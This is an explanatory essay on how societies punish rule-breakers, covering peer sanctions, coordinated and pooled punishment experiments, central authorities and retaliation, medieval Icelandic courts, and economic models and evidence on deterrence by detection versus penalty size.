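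What people regard as an acceptable response depends on where they live. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) showed 314 people in Quebec scenarios such as a parent swearing at a daycare centre. Participants said they would do nothing in 73 percent of cases, gossip in 12 percent, confront the person in 10 percent and avoid them in 5 percent. Nearly all the participants were women, and the scenarios were hypothetical. By contrast, in a survey of 57 countries cited in the paper, people in 26 countries considered verbal confrontation the most appropriate response. After seeing what other people had supposedly chosen, the Quebec participants moved towards the same kind of punishment. A newcomer to a village may learn to speak up or keep quiet in the same way.

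These substitutes work less well against serious offences. Molho and colleagues note that they are slow. Gossip takes time to spread, and avoiding a violent man doesn't stop him hitting someone else. They also differ little between minor and serious offences. If neighbours already refuse to speak to the man who skipped the digging, they have little left to take away when he smashes the gate. The Cologne passengers had the same problem with the cup and the bag.

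Avoidance also works only on people who need their neighbours. A landowner with his own pump and hired labour can ignore a boycott that would ruin a poor household. In a city, an offender can often find new friends a few streets away. Gossip spreads without a fair hearing for the person it concerns, so a false rumour can do as much harm as a true one.

### Safety in numbers

Neighbours can also confront an offender together, and a man who would attack one neighbour may hesitate to attack ten. In Alanya, the fishers support whoever is defending his turn at a site, and in Vilela Mendes's 2004 model neighbours punish only when at least two of them agree. The Cologne experiment did not test group confrontation, since the actors approached only people standing alone.

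*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models people who first signal to one another, at a small cost, that they are willing to punish. They punish free-riders only if enough others have signalled too, and the total cost of punishing falls as more people join in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neighbour who confronts the gate-smasher alone can expect harm worth 100 coins. If ten confront him together and intimidate him enough to reduce their total expected harm to 50 coins, each can expect to lose only 5. A neighbour who signals willingness to act and finds no support loses almost nothing, because nobody acts. In older models, the first few punishers in a population die out because they suffer heavy losses alone. With this coordination, punishers in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model can spread from small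 numbers, and groups do better once they have.

The argument assumes that the punishers can find one another before the offender finds them, and that a larger group is safer. If the offender has brothers who will fight for him, ten neighbours confronting him may start a larger feud than one would.

*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) models a more formal kind of coordination, in which people pay into a punishment fund before the public goods game begins. Most models allow funds only against free-riders. García and Traulsen also allowed funds that fine contributors, and let each player's behaviour depend on which funds existed. Together with the option of staying out of the game, this gave 65 strategies. They simulated populations in which people tended to copy strategies that earned high payoffs.

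When people could not see the funds, funds for punishing contributors appeared from time to time and lowered cooperation by about 6 percent. When people could see them, the population settled into a stable mix of supporters, who paid into a fund for punishing free-riders, and opportunists, who did not pay into it but contributed to the public good whenever the fund existed.

In the model, one supporter is enough to set up the fund. Groups have five members, contributing costs 1, and each contribution is tripled and shared among the other members. Paying into the fund costs another 0.7.

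- A supporter always has a fund in place, so everybody contributes, and the supporter earns 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3.
- An opportunist earns 3 − 1 = 2 if at least one of the other four members is a supporter. Otherwise nobody contributes and the opportunist earns 0.
- If *x* is the share of opportunists in the population, all four others are opportunists with probability *x*⁴. An opportunist therefore earns 2(1 − *x*⁴) on average.

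The mix is stable when supporters and non-supporters earn the same, which happens when *x*⁴ = 0.35, so *x* is about 0.77. This means 23 percent of the population support the fund, and about 73 percent of groups have one. For groups of 50, the same formula gives a little over 2 percent supporters and a fund in about two-thirds of groups.

These numbers rest on generous assumptions. A single supporter could hardly finance a real police force, and the result also requires that everybody can see whether the fund exists. In the model, a fund can fine contributors, but offenders cannot take revenge on the individuals who paid for their punishment. The model therefore explains how a minority can pay for enforcement, but not how it survives retaliation.

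### Guala's objection

In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people will pay to punish free-riders in a laboratory, but denied that this shows how groups maintain cooperation elsewhere. He argued that anthropologists' accounts of small societies contain few cases of individuals making serious sacrifices to punish free-riders. People mostly ridicule offenders, gossip about them, avoid them or act against them as a group.

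Raihani and Bshary similarly suggest that laboratory players punish as much as they do partly because the games give them few other options. A player who could walk away, find another partner or refuse a later favour might never pay to punish. People in small non-industrial societies also punish less than Western students in the same games, and they are less likely to punish on someone else's behalf.

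Punishment may be rare because the threat of it works. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's groups with anonymous punishment, players assigned an average of 0.96 punishment points in the first half of the experiment and 0.29 in the second, while contributions rose from 12.3 to 14.8 tokens. Someone who observed only the second half would have seen very little punishment in a group that depended on it. But this explanation holds only where people mostly keep the rules. Passengers watched 404 violations on the platforms in Cologne, and about 85 percent of them said nothing.

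Another reply is that the objection depends on a narrow definition of punishment, since ordinary people do respond to violations. Passengers in Cologne withheld help from the actors who littered, and Molho and colleagues' participants confronted offenders in a third of cases. But withholding help takes little effort, and many of the confrontations in the diaries may have been no more than a sharp word to a friend. Guala's point was about punishment that requires a large sacrifice from the punisher, so these examples are closer to his account than to the one based on laboratory experiments.

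The hardest case for the view that neighbours hold back because confronting an offender alone is risky is one where peers impose heavy penalties without a state behind them. Raihani and Bshary cite the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya whose men beat members of their own age group for cowardice in battle. Even there, age-mates punish together, so no man has to take on the coward and his friends alone.

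## How can a central authority punish without retaliation?

A police force gives its officers the same safety in numbers as the Turkana age-mates, but it doesn't have to gather a crowd for each case. If the man who smashed the sluice gate hits the officer who comes to arrest him, more officers will follow, and if he fetches his brothers, the officers will still outnumber them.

### What protects an officer

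The most obvious protection against retaliation is superior strength. The state needs that strength where the officer is working, since a large army in the capital is little help to a constable in a valley that one armed family controls. The state also depends on most people not resisting at the same time, because a force that can overpower any one household in a village could not overpower all of them at once.

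An officer also acts on behalf of an office. She had no quarrel with the gate-smasher before the arrest, and if she draws a salary, she earns the same whether or not he pays his fine. He therefore has less reason to take the penalty as a personal attack. Raihani and Bshary suggest that punishment may restore cooperation better when institutions stop punishers from using it to get ahead of others. Revenge also achieves less against an office. If only one man in a village is brave enough to confront the gate-smasher, the gate-smasher can escape punishment by scaring that man off. If an officer resigns or dies, her employer sends another, who can continue the case from its records.

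Feuds need two sides that both claim a right to punish. A farmer who feels wronged when his neighbours block his ditch can block theirs in return. If an authority reserves punishment for itself, he can only appeal to a court, and attacking an officer is a new offence. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* makes this argument for a single punisher and tests it in a game where players had imperfect information. Having a single punisher ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation.

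Officers are also safer when the public accepts what they do, because fewer people will then hide an offender or fight for him. Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, studied this with a public goods game in which an "authority" could punish one "citizen" after everyone had chosen a contribution. The other citizens could then help or hinder the authority. When they could see the authority's decisions clearly, they were more willing to help one on a fixed salary than one who kept the penalties, even after the researchers accounted for the citizens' financial interests. When the decisions were harder to see, only the salaried authority lost support.

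Acceptance also depends on how the authority gained its position and on what it punishes. In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, an experiment with 1,541 Ugandan farmers, participants contributed more under leaders they had elected than under leaders picked by lottery. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* used stories about police penalising a man for protesting. People who morally agreed with what he did thought less of the police and were less willing to obey the law in general.

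### When the protection fails

Punishing people can be dangerous even for officials of a rich and powerful state. In January 1992, Italy's highest court upheld the convictions of hundreds of members of the Sicilian Mafia. In May the Mafia killed Giovanni Falcone, one of the magistrates who had built the case, with a bomb under a motorway, and in July it killed his colleague Paolo Borsellino. The state kept pursuing the Mafia despite the killings, and police arrested its leader, Salvatore Riina, in January 1993.

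Some states keep their officials' identities secret. In the 1990s, Colombia tried drug traffickers and guerrillas before anonymous judges, who had the same protection from retaliation as the anonymous punishers in Fehr and Gächter's laboratory. But a defendant who doesn't know who the judge is can't object that the judge has a stake in the case.

Witnesses are more exposed than officers because they often live on the same street as the offender and his friends. If only one neighbour saw the gate-smasher, the offender's brothers can prevent even a much stronger state from punishing him by frightening that neighbour into silence. The United States has a federal programme that moves endangered witnesses and gives them new names, but nobody would do this for an offence as small as a missed day of digging. Olken's anonymous comment forms in Java addressed the same fear far more cheaply, but a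 court usually needs to know who is making an accusation before it can assess the claim.

Fear can also weaken the authority. If people expect a state to lose a confrontation with a powerful family, they stop reporting the family's offences and stop helping the officers who investigate them, and the officers become easier to intimidate.

### How groups create a punisher

Groups in the laboratory can create a strong punisher from among equals. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) studied 350 people, with or without this option, in groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds.

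Each round had three stages. Each player began with a punishment power of 1 and could give some or all of it to others for free, in steps of 0.1. Next, they played a public goods game with 20 units of money each and a pot that the experimenters multiplied by 1.5. Finally, they could assign up to 10 punishment points. Each point cost the punisher 1 unit and reduced the target's money by a number of units equal to the punisher's power.

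Under these rules, a player who keeps all 20 units ends up 14 units better off than if he had contributed them. A punisher with a power of 1 can spend ten points on him and still leave him 4 units ahead. If others have raised the punisher's power to 3, five points take 15 units from him, so free-riding leaves him 1 unit worse off than contributing. Everyone saw who had punished whom, so the target could strike back in the next round, but the more power he had given away, the less damage he could do.

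Gross and colleagues compared three versions of the game:

- In 27 groups, players could transfer power as they liked. Contributions rose slightly, by about 0.2 units a round.
- In 16 groups, everyone kept a power of 1. Contributions fell by about 0.3 units a round.
- Another 27 groups each received a copy of the power transfers that one of the free groups had made, so power was just as concentrated but nobody had chosen who held it. The trend in contributions was not significantly different from the one in groups with fixed power.

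In the free groups, 37 percent of players gave away power at the first opportunity. Most of them punished little, and they gave their power to players who had contributed and had punished free-riders. The recipients spent so much on punishment that they earned less than the others. Players also contributed more as soon as power became more concentrated, which suggests they were responding to the threat of punishment as well as to actual penalties. Players did not punish one another for giving power away, although doing so looks like second-order free-riding.

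Ten of the 27 free groups failed, and their contributions declined. They started out about as cooperative as the successful groups and gave away about as much power during the first two-thirds of the game. But they passed power in circles or spread it among several members, and less often gave it to the member who reliably punished free-riders. The experiment can't show how much of the successful groups' gain came from protection against revenge, because concentrating power also made punishment cheaper.

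*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) describes an experiment in which one randomly chosen member of each group of four could steal half of what the other three had. Each victim could then pay to reclaim the stolen money, and one victim's action was enough to restore everybody's. Group membership changed after each of the 30 rounds, and from the sixteenth round onwards a thief whose victims reclaimed the money also paid a penalty.

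Each victim would prefer that another pay to reclaim the money. Suppose that reclaiming it costs half of what each victim lost, and that each victim independently waits with probability *q*. A victim who waits loses the money only if both of the others wait too, which happens with probability *q*². Acting and waiting are equally attractive when *q*² = 0.5, so *q* is about 0.71. All three then wait with probability *q*³, or about 35 percent, and the thief keeps the money even though any one of them would have gained by acting. With ten victims, the same calculation gives 46 percent.

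Diekmann and Przepiorka made this easier in some groups by letting one member punish at a slightly lower cost than the rest. They also varied whether punishing cost a victim more or less than the theft had.

| Cost of punishing | Members | Thief punished | Punished by exactly one victim | Theft rate once there was a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the loss | All equal | 73% | 50% | 39% |
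| Less than the loss | One stronger | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| More than the loss | All equal | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| More than the loss | One stronger | 60% | 53% | 41% |

Although the players could not talk, the weaker ones mostly left punishment to the strongest, even when the strongest lost money by punishing. Diekmann and Przepiorka argue that central punishment could have begun this way, with the strongest person in a group becoming its specialist in violence.

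These results seem to conflict with those of Gross and colleagues, since an arbitrary strong member helped in the theft game, but power that nobody had chosen to confer did not help in the public goods game. The games gave a strong player different reasons to act. In the theft game, the strong victim had lost money and could recover it with a single action. In the public goods game, a strong player had to keep paying to punish free-riders, and in the groups with copied transfers, power could go to somebody who didn't want to punish. Outside the laboratory, a strong man is safe from retaliation whether he punishes thieves or steals, so a village has good reason to care who holds that power.

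### Who pays for the punisher

The powerful players in Gross's experiment paid for punishment out of their own earnings. A permanent police force needs wages even in a year without crime, and people who expect others to pay those wages are tempted not to contribute.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let groups of five choose between punishing free-riders themselves and paying for a "police". A player could stay out of the game and take a safe 40 cents, or join in and contribute either 50 cents or nothing to a pot that the experimenters multiplied by 3.1. Under peer punishment, players saw the contributions and could then pay 50 cents for each free-rider they wanted to fine €1. Under pool punishment, players decided whether to pay a 50-cent tax before they knew whether anyone would free-ride. The police then fined each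 free-rider €1 for every player who had paid the tax.

Eight groups had both options for 25 rounds. Players used both only a little in the first ten rounds. From the eleventh round, players who contributed to the pot but did not pay for punishment faced the same fines as free-riders. In the last ten rounds, a majority paid the tax 87.5 percent of the time, and at most two of the five players used peer punishment in any round.

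The fine on non-payers mattered so much because it kept the police funded. If all five players contribute and nobody pays the tax, each earns €1.05. If everybody also pays the tax, each earns 55 cents, which is still more than the 40 cents for staying out. Without the fine, anyone who stops paying the tax saves 50 cents, so the police run out of money. With the fine, a player who stops while the other four continue saves 50 cents but loses €4. All five would earn more if they stopped together, but anyone who stopped first would lose money. In six groups that had only the pool option, average earnings fell by about a third after the fines on non-payers began.

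The title's claim that people prefer pool punishment is stronger than the evidence. Players kept paying partly because leaving was expensive, and few people need to use peer punishment when nobody is free-riding. The experiment also did not test whether people want a police force to protect them from revenge, since players could not target a particular person for punishment.

If the pool is short of money, its survival can depend on whom it fines first. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) illustrates this with four people who each have 1 token and can keep it or give it to a pool that fines only non-payers. The table shows what a person ends up with, depending on how many of the other three pay and how much the pool can take from non-payers for each token it collects.

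| Others who pay | Payer | Non-payer, if the pool takes 1 per token | Non-payer, if the pool takes 3 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −8 |

Paying into the pool makes sense when everyone else does it but not when nobody does, so the group can settle into either habit. If the pool spends its money on punishing other offenders first, it may have none left to fine non-payers, and the group then settles into not paying.

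Ozono and colleagues tested this with groups of four over 15 rounds. When the pool could take only 1 token from offenders for each token it collected, groups contributed much more to the public good if the pool fined non-payers (those who didn't fund the pool) before free-riders (those who didn't contribute to the public good). They didn't end up richer, because they kept paying for enforcement after everyone was contributing. A pool that fined only non-payers collected plenty of money but did little for cooperation. When the experimenters tripled the pool's resources, the order no longer mattered, because there was enough money to punish both. A rich state can therefore punish thieves and tax evaders at the same time, while a poor one may have to secure its taxes first. Ozono and colleagues add that a pool that fines non-payers first builds up a larger surplus, so a ruler who could keep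 the surplus might choose that system.

### Courts without police

Medieval Iceland had a central authority that judged offences but had no force of its own. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, drawing on work by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. Courts decided what counted as an offence and who was guilty. An elected *law speaker* memorised and recited the whole law, answered litigants' questions about it and had final authority over what it said. Victims or their families, rather than officials, had to collect the fines, and they had the right to prosecute and to keep the money.

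A victim who was too weak to collect could sell the claim to somebody stronger. Suppose a court awards a poor farmer 100 coins against a neighbour with armed relatives. A chieftain with more men might buy the claim for 60 coins and collect the full 100. The farmer then doesn't have to face the neighbour, who can't count on the farmer's weakness to avoid paying. But buyers will offer less when the offender is harder to defeat, so claims against the most powerful men are worth the least.

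Iceland had no state from the late ninth century to the middle of the thirteenth. By the end, a few families held most of the power and fought one another, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king. In *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, Gogłoza criticises modern anarchists who look to this society as a historical example.

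The Icelandic courts were useful even without police, because everyone could learn from a public verdict which side was in the wrong. Hadfield and Weingast built a model of law around this role in *What is Law?* (2012) and used it to reinterpret historical cases in *Law without the State* (2013). In the model, an institution classifies conduct as wrongful or not, and ordinary people do all the punishing.

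The model has one seller and two buyers. In an example with invented numbers, each buyer pays 50 coins a season for goods that are worth 100 to the buyer and cost the seller 30. Occasionally the seller can save the 30 by skimping on one buyer's goods, which makes them worthless. If only the cheated buyer stays away the next season, the seller loses 20 coins of profit and is still 10 ahead. If both buyers stay away, he loses 40, so cheating leaves him 10 worse off.

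Two things could prevent the joint boycott. First, the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. One may regard a late delivery as a disaster, while the other has a full storeroom and hardly notices. An institution that publicly rules on these cases, such as a court, a guild or a council of elders, gives the buyers a shared answer. The seller can also predict its rulings, so he knows what to avoid.

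Second, a boycott is expensive for a buyer who wasn't cheated. Suppose an undeterred seller would cheat each buyer one season in ten. A buyer can expect to make 40 coins a season from that seller, against 50 if the seller is always honest. Joining the boycott costs 40 coins now and protects 10 in every later season, so it pays if the buyer expects to trade for more than four further seasons and doesn't much mind waiting. If the court condemns only half of what this buyer considers cheating, the boycott protects only 5 coins a season and the buyer needs more than eight further seasons.

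In the model, neither buyer can rely on the other to do the boycotting. If one keeps buying from a seller the court has condemned, the other buyer and the seller both conclude that this buyer no longer finds the court's rulings worth defending. They expect no more boycotts, and the seller can cheat freely from then on. Each buyer therefore punishes wrongs done to the other in order to stay protected.

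Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why legal systems tend to have certain features. People will take on the burden of punishing only if they expect the rules to protect them too, so the rules must be general and impersonal. The rules must also be stable, or people who join a boycott today would have little reason to expect protection later. People with unusual needs must also be able to bring their complaints and have the court take them into account.

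The model proves that such an order is possible but does not explain how one would arise. It also requires every buyer to take part in the boycott. With two buyers, each one matters, but in a town of ten thousand hardly anyone would notice if one customer kept buying, so the incentive to join the boycott would be much weaker. The seller in the model also cannot take revenge on those who boycott him, although the gate-smasher could.

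A verdict may still make retaliation less dangerous. A court's ruling can replace the signals that punishers exchange in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, because it reaches everyone at once and neighbours who act on it can expect others to join them.

Hadfield and Weingast also ask whether a legal system with only central punishment would have the features people associate with the rule of law. In their model, the rules are general, stable and open because ordinary people would otherwise stop enforcing them. A ruler whose police need no help from the public has less reason to keep the rules that way.

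## How do detection and penalty size combine to deter?

An officer who can punish safely still deters nobody if she never finds out who broke the rule. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how far a larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance of detection.

### The condition for deterrence

Suppose that breaking a rule brings a gain *g*, that an enforcer detects and punishes the violation with probability *p*, and that the penalty is *f*. A violator keeps *g* if he escapes and ends up with *g* − *f* if he doesn't. On average he gets

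(1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*g* − *f*) = *g* − *pf*

Someone who cares only about this average obeys the rule when the expected sanction, *pf*, exceeds the gain, *g*. Dividing by *f* shows that the detection rate, *p*, must be greater than *g*/*f*. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham, quoted in the Minnesota House Research Department's *Deterrence Theory in Criminal Justice Policy*, held that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. The condition *pf* > *g* also accounts for the chance of escaping punishment.

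In this example with invented numbers, a household gains 10 coins by skipping the canal digging, and a man gains 500 by smashing the sluice gate. Neighbours see 60 percent of both kinds of violation, but fear of retaliation limits them to a penalty of 30. An authority sees 1 percent of the skipped digging and may fine 200 each time. It sees 20 percent of the gate smashing and may impose a penalty of 5,000.

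| Enforcer | Violation | Gain | Detection | Penalty | Expected sanction | Deters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Lapse | 10 | 60% | 30 | 18 | Yes |
| Neighbours | Serious offence | 500 | 60% | 30 | 18 | No |
| Authority | Lapse | 10 | 1% | 200 | 2 | No |
| Authority | Serious offence | 500 | 20% | 5,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Authority, if neighbours report half the lapses they see | Lapse | 10 | 30% | 200 | 60 | Yes |

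Neighbours can stop the lapse but would need a penalty above 833 to stop the gate-smasher. The authority can stop the gate-smasher but cannot stop the lapse on its own. In the last row the fine is still 200, but the authority now learns of 30 percent of lapses, so the expected sanction rises from 2 to 60, far more than is needed. The same fine deters the lapse once the authority learns of more than one case in twenty, which happens if neighbours report just over one in twelve of the lapses they see. If they report half, the authority could cut the fine to 34.

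The table assumes that detection always leads to punishment. If neighbours punish only half of the violations they see, because each waits for someone else to act, the expected sanction from neighbours falls to 9 and skipping the digging is worthwhile again. If courts convict only half of the gate-smashers whom the police identify, the expected sanction from the authority falls to 500, which no longer exceeds the gain.

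### Becker's case for rare detection

The authority could also deter lapses without any help, by raising the fine above 1,000. One percent of 1,000 is 10, so any larger fine makes the digging worthwhile, at least on paper. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, worked out when this kind of policy is the cheapest one. He added up what society loses from crime:

*L* = *D* + *C* + *bpfO*

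Here *D* is the harm from offences minus the offenders' gains, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the loss from punishment, where *O* is the number of offences and *b* depends on the form of punishment. For fines, *b* is about zero because other people receive what the offender pays. For prison, it is more than one because the offender suffers and the public also pays for guards and buildings.

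Suppose that offenders respond only to the expected sanction, and the authority halves its detection of serious offences from 20 to 10 percent while doubling the penalty to 10,000. The expected sanction is still 1,000, so people commit as many offences as before. The harm and the loss from punishment stay the same, but policing costs less. Moving to 5 percent and 20,000 saves money again, and so on, until the authority catches almost nobody and imposes ruinous penalties on the few it does catch.

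English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders. Becker thought this might be because the cost of more police is obvious, while harsher sentences seem to cost nothing.

Becker did not think it described the best policy for real offenders, though. Judges commonly believed, and early statistical work suggested, that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. In his theory, this means they like risk. A 10 percent chance of losing 100 coins costs the same on average as a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, but a cautious person fears the second more, while someone who likes risk fears the first more. If offenders like risk, cutting detection and raising penalties in proportion leads to more crime, and the best policy combines moderate detection with moderate penalties.

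Bentham recommended that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be. Becker replied that this holds only when the chance of punishment is fixed. An authority that can choose both the chance and the severity should often raise them together as offences become more harmful. American figures on seven felonies fitted this, since the more serious ones generally had both higher conviction rates and longer prison terms.

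### What limits the size of a penalty

An offender can't pay more than he has, so a household that owns 400 coins faces an expected sanction of at most 4 when the authority detects 1 percent of lapses, however large the official fine is. The authority would have to detect more than 2.5 percent to make the household dig. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, credit Becker with first showing that the best fine equals the offender's entire wealth if people are indifferent to risk. Larger fines are also harder to collect. Traxler and Dusek, in *Fines, Non-Payment, and Revenues*, estimate that a 10 percent higher speeding fine reduces the share of drivers who pay on time by 1.2 percentage points.

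Detecting violations earlier and more often can deter people who have too little wealth to pay large fines. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an act that brings a person 50 and has a one in ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law penalises him only when the harm occurs, the threat can deter him only if he has at least 500 to lose. If it reliably fines the act itself, 50 is enough. Prison can also deter people who cannot pay, but it is expensive, so Shavell would use it only after fines have exhausted an offender's wealth.

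Very large penalties for small lapses also strike people as unfair. Becker noted, crediting the economist Evsey Domar, that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. If the village authority raises its fine for missed digging from 200 to 1,000 coins and judges respond by convicting a fifth as often, the expected sanction stays at 2. Becker also considered that society might object to treating equally guilty people so differently. He measured this inequality by dividing the standard deviation of the punishment by its average, which gives √((1 − *p*)/*p*). The result is about 0.8 when detection is 60 percent and about 10 when it is 1 percent. In the second case, one offending household in a hundred loses more than 1,000 coins and the other 99 lose nothing.

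Some of the people fined will be innocent. A farmer who was ill on the day of the digging may be unable to prove it, or a neighbour may falsely report someone out of spite. Such mistakes are unjust, and they also weaken deterrence because a household that obeys the rule may still be fined. If the authority wrongly punishes an obedient household with probability *e*, the condition becomes (*p* − *e*)*f* > *g*. If reports raise detection to 30 percent and 5 percent of obedient households are wrongly fined, the fine of 200 deters violations that gain the household less than 50, instead of less than 60.

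*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that audits people who might cheat its decision system. The firm can choose any mix of audits and penalties that keeps the expected sanction just high enough to prevent cheating. If it considers only its own costs, it picks the largest penalty allowed and the fewest audits, as in Becker's argument. The paper then adds the harm to people the firm falsely accuses, and assumes that this harm grows faster than the penalty. If the harm grows with the square of the penalty, doubling the penalty and halving the audits produces half as many false accusations, each four times as harmful, so the total harm doubles. The best penalty is then moderate and doesn't depend on how much cheaters stand to gain, so when the gain rises, the firm should audit more and keep the penalty the same. This result depends on the assumption about how fast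 the harm grows.

Heavy penalties for small offences also remove what economists call *marginal deterrence*, the reason to stop at a small offence. Suppose a man can gain 2,000 by draining the canal onto his land at night, and 2,100 if he also smashes the gate so that nobody can close it. If the penalty is 5,000 for either act and the authority catches him 30 percent of the time, the expected sanction is 1,500 both ways, so he does better by smashing the gate. If the penalty for draining the canal alone is 4,000, its expected sanction is 1,200. Smashing the gate then adds 300 to the expected sanction and only 100 to his gain, so he leaves it intact.

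Extreme penalties may not even save money when the same patrol looks for several kinds of offence. Shavell (1991), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, distinguishes effort that catches one type of offender from effort that catches many, such as a policeman walking a beat. Extreme penalties are the best choice for every offence only when enforcement is of the first kind. A canal guard whose rounds reveal 20 percent of gate-smashing might also find 20 percent of missed digging, and a fine just above 50 would then be enough to deter missed digging.

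### Certainty and severity

In the deterrence condition, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but most research on crime finds that the two are not equally effective. Nagin (2013), a criminologist, concluded in his review *Deterrence* that studies of police presence consistently find deterrent effects, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reached a similar view from the economics literature in *Criminal Deterrence*.

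Nagin's later chapter with the same short title, *Deterrence*, describes the main studies. Longer sentences had their strongest effect in California, where a third conviction for certain serious felonies could mean 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok found that arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among people with two such convictions than among people who had stood trial for a second one but received a lesser conviction. Other studies found little or no effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide, and in Florida offending barely changed at 18, when young people start to face the harsher adult courts. Hjalmarsson found that young American men put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher after reaching legal adulthood, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

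When Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at randomly chosen high-crime spots, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. After German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, street crimes such as robbery immediately rose sharply, while fraud, which patrols do little to prevent, rose less.

These numbers aren't enough to settle the comparison. The drop in California was larger than the drop from doubled patrols, but the threatened sentence had also become far longer, and nobody knows how much the extra patrols raised a thief's chance of arrest. The two policies differ more clearly in cost. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the long sentences cost far more than the value of the crimes they prevented.

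Speeding fines allow a cleaner test, because a driver just above a threshold pays much more than one just below it. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dusek and Traxler used speed camera records covering more than a million cars. After receiving a ticket, drivers sped a third less often, and the rate of repeat offences fell by 70 percent. The size of the fine hardly mattered. People who had paid 35 euros were as likely to obey the limit afterwards as those who had paid 70, according to the Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*. Traxler's explanation is that a ticket teaches drivers that the cameras work. Both fines were small, however, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a fine of thousands.

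Detection can also rise without more officers. A Washington Monthly article on the work of the economist Jennifer Doleac reports that when Denmark began recording the DNA of people charged with felonies, their later conviction rate fell by 42 percent. The number of crimes they committed probably fell by more, since a DNA record makes conviction easier.

The best evidence that harsher penalties deter crime comes from a mass pardon in Italy. Released prisoners knew that if they offended again, they would have to serve the rest of their old sentence as well as the new one. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, reports that each 10 percent increase in the prospective sentence went with 7.4 percent fewer convictions. It notes that prisoners who faced shorter added sentences had also spent longer in overcrowded prisons, which may have made them more likely to reoffend.

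Becker would have explained the pattern by offenders' taste for risk. Nagin's simpler explanation is that an arrest brings shame and can lead to the loss of friends or work, however light the sentence. Adding this informal sanction *s* to the condition makes it *p*(*f* + *s*) > *g*. If, again with invented numbers, the fine is 200 and the informal sanction is equivalent to another 300, the expected sanction at 1 percent detection is 5. Doubling the fine raises it to 7, and doubling detection raises it to 10.

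Nagin therefore emphasizes the certainty of *apprehension*. Punishment requires an arrest, a prosecution, a conviction and a sentence, each with its own probability, and nearly all the evidence concerns arrest. Visible police can also deter thieves before there is anyone to arrest, so arrest statistics understate the risk those thieves perceived. The penalty must still be unpleasant. In one randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced a nearly certain jail term, even a short one.

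Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object that researchers usually study certainty alone, although every punishment also has some severity and delay. They suspect that severity does little when certainty is low. The deterrence condition already implies this, since adding 100 to a fine raises the expected sanction by 1 at 1 percent detection and by 60 at 60 percent. Mears and Stafford doubt that research has established when legal punishments deter at all, whereas Durlauf and Nagin call the evidence for substantial deterrent effects overwhelming. The two pairs disagree partly because they have different things in mind, since Durlauf and Nagin rely heavily on studies of the police and agree that harsher sentences do little.

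Programmes that combine certainty and severity have had some of the larger effects. In *focused deterrence*, officials warn a small number of high-risk people, often gang members, that the next shooting will bring every available penalty, and also offer them help. Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, reviewed 50 evaluations and found 23 percent less crime on average than in comparison groups. In the nine randomised trials, which give the more reliable estimate, the reduction was 16 percent. The programmes also include social services and community action, so these figures don't separate out the effect of a greater fear of getting caught.

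An authority's promise to catch people must also remain believable to deter violations. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), a larger penalty lowers the detection rate an authority needs, as in the formula *g*/*f*. But when the authority decides where to look as it goes along, harsh penalties deter only if it is committed to gathering information. If it raises fines and then withdraws its inspectors, it can lose the deterrence it gained.

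### Who should enforce a rule

If detection matters this much, the people who already know who broke a rule are valuable. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified ways of enforcing the law by the type of sanction, when the law steps in, and who takes action. In his 2003 chapter, which follows the same outline, he argues that the law should use what private people, especially victims, know when they can identify the violator with little effort, and that public agents should usually do the work when the violator is hard to find or catch.

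This fits much of existing law. Victims of a broken contract know who broke it, and victims of a car crash usually know who caused it, so the law lets them sue and keep the damages, which gives them a reason to come forward. When a driver hides his identity by fleeing the scene, the state may treat the accident as a crime and send the police after him. Ordinary people can't see into a restaurant's kitchen or judge the design of a nuclear plant, so inspectors check those.

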